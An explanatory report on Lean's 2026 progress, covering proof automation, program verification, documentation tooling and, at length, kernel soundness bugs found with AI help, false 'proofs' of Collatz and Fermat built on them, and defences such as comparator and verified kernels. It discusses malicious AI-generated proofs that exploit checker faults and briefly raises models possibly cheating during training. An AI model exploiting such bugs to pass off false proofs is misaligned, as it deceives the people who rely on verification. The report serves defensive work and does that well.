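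`bv_decide` is weaker when a statement contains functions that it can't translate into circuits. The Lean Language Reference gives an example in its notes for version 4.34.0, shown here with two variables renamed:

```
opaque g : UInt8 → UInt8

example (x y d : UInt8) (h0 : d = x ||| y)
    (h1 : g d &&& 0xC0 = 0) :
    g (x ||| y) &&& 0x40 = 0 := by
  grind => bv_decide
```

The symbols `|||` and `&&&` combine two numbers bit by bit with "or" and "and". The function `g` is opaque, so no proof can use its definition. In binary, `0xC0` is 11000000 and `0x40` is 01000000. Hypothesis `h1` therefore means that the top two bits of `g d` are zero, and the goal is to show that the second-highest bit of `g (x ||| y)` is zero. This follows because `d` and `x ||| y` are equal.

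On its own, `bv_decide` replaces `g d` and `g (x ||| y)` with two unrelated variables. The SAT solver can set `g d` to 0 and `g (x ||| y)` to 01000000, which gives a false counterexample. Inside `grind`, the hypothesis `h0` has already merged `d` with `x ||| y`, and therefore `g d` with `g (x ||| y)`. Since version 4.34.0 (September 2026), `bv_decide` passes such equalities to the SAT solver, which then finds no counterexample.

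### A shared engine for tactics

In 2026 the team began moving its tactics onto a new framework called SymM. `grind`, `bv_decide` and a tactic called `cbv` now share its rewriting engine. `cbv` proves statements by calculation, so it can show that 5! < 2^7 by working out that 120 < 128. Moving the preparatory stage of `bv_decide` to SymM made it up to six times faster on large problems with a lot of rewriting.

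The framework includes a new simplifier. It appears to be the one the Lean FRO promised in its Year 3 roadmap, which would work like `simp` but handle industrial-scale problems. Version 4.30.0 also added an interactive mode, `sym =>`, in which users control each step instead of leaving the whole strategy to `grind`.

For the period to February 2027, the team wants its automation to fail quickly, with an explanation, when it can't prove a goal. This is meant to help AI agents as well as people, since AI-generated proofs have become a major source of `grind` and `bv_decide` use.

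### Verifying programs with loops

Most everyday programs change variables inside loops, and Lean programmers can write this way with `do` notation. The following function, adapted from the notes for version 4.34.0, adds up a list of numbers:

```
def addAll (xs : List Nat) : StateM Nat Unit
    requires total => total = 0
    ensures _ total => total = xs.sum
  := do
  for x in xs invariant pref _ total => total = pref.sum do
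    modify (· + x)
```

The function's loop adds each element of the list to one stored number, `total`. The `requires` line is a precondition, which the caller must meet by starting `total` at 0. In return, the function guarantees the postcondition in the `ensures` line, that `total` ends up as the sum of the list. Without the precondition, a caller could start with `total` at 10 and get a result that is 10 too high.

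The list can have any length, so no tool can verify the loop by trying every case. Instead, the programmer provides a loop invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after every pass. In this example, the invariant is that `total` equals the sum of `pref`, the elements processed so far. For the list 3, 4, 5, `total` starts at 0 and becomes 3, 7 and then 12.

The tactic `vcgen` turns the program and its annotations into verification conditions, ordinary mathematical statements that together imply that the program is correct:

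- If `total` is 0 at the start, it equals the sum of the empty list.
- If `total` equals the sum of `pref`, then `total + x` equals the sum of `pref` with `x` added at the end.
- If `total` equals the sum of `pref` and `pref` is the whole list, then `total` equals `xs.sum`.

The tactic finds these conditions by working backwards through the program. For each statement, it computes the weakest precondition, which is the least that must be true beforehand for the desired result to follow. For example, if `total` must be 7 after the loop adds `x`, then `total + x` must be 7 before. The remaining conditions contain no loops, and `grind` can often prove them.

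The team's earlier tactic, `mvcgen`, does the same for a separate theorem about a finished program. Lean's tutorial *Verifying Imperative Programs Using mvcgen* compares it with ordinary proofs. The two are about equally short for a simple sum, and the ordinary proof is shorter for a function that checks a list for duplicates. But the ordinary proofs work only because the loops are small, and someone verifying a larger function would have to copy parts of the program into the proof. `mvcgen` avoids this copying, and it can handle loops that stop early.

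The duplicate checker also shows why verified containers matter. It keeps the elements it has seen in a hash set, and its invariant is that the set contains exactly the elements processed so far and that those elements have no repeats. `grind` proves all the resulting conditions using the library's existing theorems about hash sets and lists.

### What is still experimental

`vcgen` began as an experimental rewrite of `mvcgen` on the SymM framework. When it first appeared, in version 4.31.0 (June 2026), it was over 100 times faster than `mvcgen` on some synthetic benchmarks, according to the Lean Language Reference. Real programs may gain much less. The same release made `while` loops verifiable if the user supplies an invariant and, to prove that the loop ends, a quantity that shrinks with every pass.

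The new `do` notation is partly finished. Its elaborator became the default in version 4.32.0 of July 2026, just within Year 3. It gives more precise messages, such as a warning that points to unreachable code. It also changed the meaning of some existing programs, because a `return` inside certain nested blocks now leaves the whole surrounding block, as the Lean Language Reference notes. The Lean FRO had promised async/await syntax as part of the new notation, but its fourth roadmap doesn't mention that syntax.

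In version 4.34.0, writing `requires`, `ensures` or `invariant` directly in a program still produced a warning that the syntax was experimental. The developers scheduled a major release of `vcgen` for version 4.35.0, which came out on 12 October 2026. By November, the reference manual for Lean 4.37.0-rc1 (2026) had separate chapters for `vcgen` and `mvcgen`. The team expects to fully support the `requires`, `ensures` and `invariant` notation by February 2027.

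### The missing counterexample generator

When automation fails to prove a statement, the automation may be too weak or the statement may be false. A counterexample generator would help users tell which by searching for values that make the statement false. The Lean FRO promised a first usable version for Year 3, and in January de Moura still listed it among the goals for 2026. The fourth roadmap omits it without explanation, and the highlights of the releases from May to September 2026 don't include one.

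Users have partial substitutes. `bv_decide` reports counterexamples to statements about fixed-width numbers, and the integer solver in `grind` can construct values that satisfy the known facts. Neither covers Lean statements in general, and the example with `g` shows that a reported counterexample can be wrong.

### Verso and the manual

Code examples in documentation go out of date, especially for a language that changes every month. The Lean FRO created an authoring tool, Verso, in its first year partly to prevent this. A Verso document is a Lean file. When the author builds it, Lean elaborates the examples like any other code, so an example that no longer works causes an error. Authors can also record the output they expect, including error messages, and Lean compares it with the actual output.

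Verso saves the information Lean produces when it checks each example, so readers of the web page can point at a name to see its type, or at a step in a proof to see what remains to be proved. The developers have extended these checks to docstrings, the short descriptions that programmers write next to their code. The checks don't cover the surrounding prose, so an explanation can be wrong even if its example works.

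The reference manual was still unfinished after Year 1, but by August 2025 it was online and had a chapter on `grind`. By November 2026 it had 27 numbered chapters, from the type system to external kernels. The notes from the January 2026 meeting, however, describe the documentation for Std as "a bit behind".

The team also moved two textbooks, *Theorem Proving in Lean* and *Functional Programming in Lean*, to Verso, and used it to rebuild the Lean website in 2025. Verso can now produce PDFs and interactive web pages from one source, as the organization had promised for Year 3. An extension called Verso Blueprints adds diagrams showing how the results in a large project depend on one another. The team will judge these tools by how many people use them and by the papers and teaching materials that appear.

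### Clearer error messages

In 2025 the developers made a list of Lean's worst error messages and worked through it. One of the most notorious appeared when Lean couldn't determine which operation a symbol such as `+` stood for. It read "typeclass instance problem is stuck, it is often due to metavariables". Metavariables are placeholders that Lean has yet to fill in, but a beginner had no way to know that or to see which ones were causing the error.

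The new message identifies the types that Lean is missing and explains that Lean needs them to choose an operation. The user can often fix the problem by stating a number's type. Other messages now link to longer explanations with examples, or suggest the right name to people coming from another language. For example, a Rust programmer who looks for `Result` is directed to `Except`, Lean's equivalent.

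The work has continued in 2026. Lean used to report an "unused variable" even when a proof used the variable without naming it. Since version 4.31.0 it reports only that the code doesn't refer to the name explicitly, and since 4.33.0 the editor offers to rename the variable with one click.

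## Checking the checker: kernel bugs and independent kernels

Since the kernel checks whatever the rest of Lean produces, readers need to trust only the kernel's roughly 8,000 lines of C++ to believe a theorem. That is short enough for one person to read and for others to reimplement from scratch.

The kernel can go wrong if its logic contains a contradiction or if the program applies that logic incorrectly. Few people worry about a contradiction. Earlier work by Werner and Carneiro showed that Lean's logic is consistent if and only if a slightly extended form of standard set theory is. The extension adds infinitely many "strongly inaccessible cardinals", infinite sizes too large to reach from smaller ones by the usual operations. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) goes further and shows that the two systems prove the same statements about natural numbers and sets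 of natural numbers.

Programming mistakes are the greater danger. A soundness bug is a fault that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. One is enough to make every statement provable, because any statement follows from a contradiction. In the summer of 2026, people using AI found several such bugs in Lean's kernel within weeks.

### Why metaprograms are a risk

A Lean file can contain metaprograms, which run while Lean processes the file. Mathematicians use them to add notation and tactics, but a metaprogram can also read and write files and change what `theorem` does. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists several such tricks. By default the kernel runs in the same process, so a hostile metaprogram can also tamper with the kernel's memory.

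Lean's guide *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are written to mislead. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. The blue double check marks that the editor shows beside a proved theorem are enough for honest proofs, but the guide recommends a tool called comparator for anything else.

Comparator relies on a program called lean4export, which writes the definitions and proofs to a file of plain data. A checker then reads that file in a separate process. A metaprogram can still put a bad proof into the file, but the file contains no code that could run and interfere with the checker.

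### How comparator works

Suppose an AI company publishes a Lean proof of a famous conjecture. A skeptical reader writes a short file, the challenge, that states the conjecture without proving it. The company's file is the solution. Comparator then goes through four steps:

1. It builds the challenge and the solution in sandboxes, which limit what code running during the build can do to the rest of the computer.
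2. It exports both as plain data.
3. It checks that the solution's theorem has the same statement as the challenge. Otherwise the company could prove an easier theorem under the same name.
4. It checks that the proof uses only the axioms that the reader has allowed.

Lean's kernel also has to accept the exported proof. The reader can check the proof with nanoda as well, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. A false proof then passes only if both kernels accept it.

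The tool's documentation on Reservoir lists three conditions for this guarantee. The sandbox must not let a program escape. The reader must not have compiled the solution beforehand, since compiling it could have altered the challenge. At least one of the kernels in use must be correct.

Carneiro's lean4lean, another external checker, is written in Lean. *Lean4Lean* reported that it could check all of Mathlib and ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel. Carneiro is working on a proof that it is correct. However, he derived it directly from the official kernel's C++ code, so it probably has some of the same bugs, as Reservoir's *Lean-for-Lean* acknowledges.

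The Lean FRO encourages people to write more kernels. Lean's slides for a June 2026 talk argue that disagreements between independent kernels about a proof expose bugs that neither kernel would catch alone. The FRO's Lean Kernel Arena (2026) runs all the kernels on a shared set of tests. The downloadable version contains 140 tests that a checker should accept and 97 that it should reject.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

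The first soundness bug of the summer did little harm. Patrick Hulin found it with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the developers released a fix on 22 July. The kernel rejected definitions and theorems containing free variables (variables that nothing in the term introduces), but it didn't check for them in opaque declarations, whose contents proofs can't use. According to Lean's notes on version 4.32.1 (2026), exploiting the bug required running a metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks already worked. Comparator was not affected.

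Three days later Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written in Lean with AI assistance. The conjecture is that you will eventually reach 1 from any positive whole number if you keep halving the number when it is even, and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, you get 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Nobody had found an exception. Lean's kernel and nanoda both accepted Kumar's proof, and Lean listed no axioms behind it.

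The proof was a stunt that, according to a comment on the LessWrong post, Kumar used to help launch his company, which works with Candle, a verified proof checker he co-wrote. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a kernel bug, reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, and reported it as issue #14576. The team had a fix within an hour and released version 4.32.2 the same day.

The bug was in the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types. An inductive type is defined by the ways of building its values, and it is nested if it appears inside another type:

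```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

Here a tree is a node with a list of smaller trees. To handle `Tree` inside `List`, the kernel generates an auxiliary type for lists of trees and works with that. `List` uses its parameter as the type of its elements, but some containers have a parameter that doesn't appear in any of their fields. Such a parameter was missing from the auxiliary type, so the kernel never checked whether the expression given for it made sense.

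Writing the declaration as ordinary Lean code would have produced an error, because the elaborator does check that expression. Kumar's code avoided this check by sending the declaration straight to the kernel. Comparator didn't catch the bad declaration because the export preserved it and the official kernel accepted it again.

Nanoda did check the expression that the official kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug. When a term extracted a field from a structure, nanoda didn't verify the structure's name. Kumar's proof used an expression that nanoda wrongly accepted as the one that the official kernel didn't check. Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and the fix was a week old, so only an outdated copy of nanoda accepted the proof. Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel.

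It seems unlikely that two unrelated bugs would line up like this. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, wrote that Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda report. Joachim Breitner of the Lean FRO suggested instead that models had just become strong enough to find such bugs. Either way, independent kernels give less protection than multiplying the odds of a bug in each would suggest, because bug reports are public and an attacker can look for a pair of faults that fit together.

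Some people proposed restricting metaprograms so that nobody could use them for this attack. De Moura called that misguided because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to reject bad declarations wherever they come from.

In a security advisory of 2 August, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) complained that the Lean project had no security policy and had not enabled private vulnerability reporting on GitHub. He also quoted de Moura's comment on the bug: "This is going to keep happening."

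### More bugs from OpenAI and Trail of Bits

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found more problems in the kernel by searching it with the company's internal models, including one specialized in cybersecurity. The team had fixed the first batch by 1 August and included fixes for three more in version 4.34.0, released on 14 September. The table leaves out findings that were not clearly soundness bugs.

| Fixed in | Fault | Other checks |
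|---|---|---|
| 4.33.0 | A gap in the module system | Comparator unaffected; nanoda caught it |
| 4.33.0 | The kernel overlooked that some types could turn out to be propositions | Comparator affected; nanoda caught it |
| 4.33.0 | Users could choose names that clashed with the kernel's own temporary names | Comparator unaffected; nanoda caught it |
| 4.34.0 | The answer to an equality question depended on earlier questions | Nanoda caught it |
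| 4.34.0 | A test for propositions answered "no" when it should have rejected the term | Nanoda accepted the false proof |
| 4.34.0 | A counter in Lean's runtime could overflow and corrupt memory | Kernels that don't use the runtime were unaffected |

The equality bug came from how the kernel stored earlier results. The kernel's equality test never accepts unequal expressions as equal, but it sometimes rejects equal ones. It might accept that `a` equals `b` and that `b` equals `c`, yet reject that `a` equals `c`. To avoid repeating work, the kernel put expressions it had found equal into groups. After accepting the first two equalities, it would then accept the third, which it would have rejected if it had checked that one first. An OpenAI agent found two ways to exploit this inconsistency. The developers replaced the groups with a record of each pair.

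The runtime bug affected the memory the kernel relied on, not the kernel's logic. Exploiting it required at least 18 GB of free memory.

In September the security company Trail of Bits published a "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits in a screenshot. The "proof" relied on a fault that the company's researchers had found while testing a code review method with GPT-5.6. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that a function for cutting strings gave one result by its logical definition and another when compiled.

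The proof used `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and accepts the answer as an axiom, so the kernel was not at fault. Lean includes that axiom in the list it prints for the theorem, and comparator would reject the proof unless the reader had allowed the axiom. The team merged a fix for the memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

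None of this shows that AI systems have cheated on their own initiative. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) wrote in December that he had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a Lean bug unless asked to. Max, who co-wrote the LessWrong post, is less sure, because it is unclear whether OpenAI found all its bugs deliberately or discovered some when models cheated during training.

Max and his co-author, Thomas, have a $256 bet. Max wins if, within a year, an AI-generated proof of a significant result passes comparator and Lean experts take at least 48 hours to discover that it is flawed. Thomas, who writes Lean metaprograms for a living, also expects more soundness bugs, but he thinks the community would spot an exploit quickly. He is relying on the community's skill and on Lean's metaprogramming tools, which let experts examine a suspicious proof in many ways. It also helps that they can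 load the exported file without running the attacker's code.

### The response in versions 4.33 to 4.35

Besides fixing bugs, the developers added checks for conditions that the kernel had previously assumed. Since version 4.33.0, the kernel compares the structure names that the old nanoda had ignored. Version 4.34.0 added a check on recursors, the rules for induction and recursion that the kernel generates for each inductive type. Lean also now requires a recent version of GMP, the library it uses for very large integers, because older versions have bugs that could lead to false proofs, according to the Lean Language Reference.

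Version 4.35.0, released in October, made external checking part of the standard tools. The new command `lake check` exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox with a stripped-down version of the official kernel. Lean now also comes with four more kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. `lake check --paranoid` runs all of them, along with a build of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption.

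The Lean FRO had promised both commands in its fourth roadmap, published about two months earlier, with a deadline of February 2027. It also planned to include comparator in the distribution and to let `lake build` skip the kernel's checks, so that users would clearly separate building from checking. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) mentions neither of these plans. Version 4.35.0 did, however, come with two verified kernels, which the roadmap had not promised.

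External checking doesn't yet scale to the largest projects, as de Moura acknowledges. Mathlib has 2.5 million lines, Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has over 13 million, and one recent project has over 50 million. The team is working on a more compact export format and on rechecking only what has changed.

### Con-leche, a kernel with a proof

Tests can show that a kernel rejects known false proofs, but not that it rejects all false proofs. Breitner wanted a checker with a proof of its reliability. On 30 July, while on leave, he asked Claude to build a version of nanoda that would use set theory to justify each step it took. It handled a good part of Mathlib but was too slow to be practical, because it had to construct an extra proof for every step. He abandoned it and turned to writing a single proof that the checker itself was correct.

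The result, con-leche, is written in Lean. Claude wrote the program and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that any collection of definitions and theorems that con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. The model interprets each type as a set and each term as a member of its type's set, so that everything con-leche accepted holds. A contradiction has no model, so con-leche can't accept one.

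This proof assumes that the set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that no consistent system of this strength can prove its own consistency. The official kernel checked the proof. A bug in that kernel would matter here only if the proof happened to rely on it, and people can recheck the proof with other kernels, so the check is less circular than it may look after the summer's bugs.

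Con-leche is fast as well as verified. On all of Mathlib, it executes 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel and finishes in about 100 seconds using eight threads. When Alpöge published an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, the Lean community used con-leche to check it.

The proof covers con-leche's source code. The program that runs also depends on Lean's compiler and runtime, including the code for large integers, and nobody has verified those. Selsam's memory bug shows that this is a real gap.

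Con-ron is meant to guard against faults in Lean's compiler and runtime, since it runs without them. Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then proved with Aeneas, a tool for verifying Rust programs in Lean, that the translation follows con-leche's algorithm. To get past both kernels, a false proof would need to exploit a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime and a matching one in Rust's, which is very unlikely. The two kernels would share any mistake in their common algorithm, but the consistency proof covers that algorithm.

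De Moura expects lean4lean to become a third verified kernel within months, once Carneiro completes his proof for it. That proof would be particularly useful because lean4lean follows the official kernel closely. In July, the proof did not yet cover inductive types, and de Moura believes that completing that part would have revealed the Collatz bug.

### Paulson's criticism

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks the problem lies in Lean's design, which puts too much in the kernel. He argued this in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Paulson, 2026), published two days after the Collatz bug was fixed. A system can derive inductive types and recursive functions from the few basic principles of set theory or simple type theory. Isabelle does this outside its kernel, so a mistake there can't produce a contradiction. Lean builds inductive types into its kernel, and the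 Collatz bug was in that part. Paulson admits that the derivations are tedious and that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

Paulson also considers stored proofs unnecessary because, as Robin Milner showed in the 1970s, a programming language can ensure that only the kernel's own functions create theorems. He compares Lean's approach to towing a spare car everywhere, only to find when the first one breaks down that the spare doesn't work either. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed.

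That last point became weaker on 1 August, when de Moura reported that nanoda had caught every bug in Selsam's first batch. Selsam found them by searching, not because nanoda had rejected somebody's proof, but anyone who ran nanoda would have been protected. The false proof that passed both kernels later that month showed that this protection is incomplete. Stored proofs also let people use a verified checker like con-leche without rebuilding the rest of Lean around it.

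Paulson's argument for a smaller kernel is stronger, and the Lean FRO is moving in that direction. While working on his first checker, Breitner wrote a tool that constructs Lean's inductive types from five basic ones and proves that the usual rules hold for them. It also caught both exploits of the equality bug. Arthur Adjedj is working on a plan to simplify the official kernel's logic and on even simpler kernels. Breitner updates con-leche's proof as the rules change, so that the simplification doesn't introduce new holes. The number of independent checkers has grown to 36.

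### What "checked in Lean" leaves open

Better kernels don't help when the formal statement itself is wrong, as in this example adapted from Xena:

```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z k : Nat, 3 ≤ k → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k
```

The definition misstates Fermat's Last Theorem because Lean's natural numbers include 0. If `x`, `y` and `z` are all 0 and `k` is 3, the two sides are equal, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts the definition because it is well-formed. People would notice this mistake when they couldn't prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous, since the proof then succeeds.

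An expert can read two lines like these in a moment, but many modern theorems need far more. A proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture depends on over 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. In the Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups that the company Axiom Math announced in October, about 5,600 lines contain the definitions that matter. According to the Xena post, its author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases. He considered the proof the best evidence that the statement was right.

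Comparator can't remove this problem, because somebody still has to write or read the challenge. The Palomar registry publishes the exact statement of each result, so readers at least know what to examine.

The statement may also be correct but weaker than readers assume. OpenAI's October collection included Lean code for 290 results, but for around 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.
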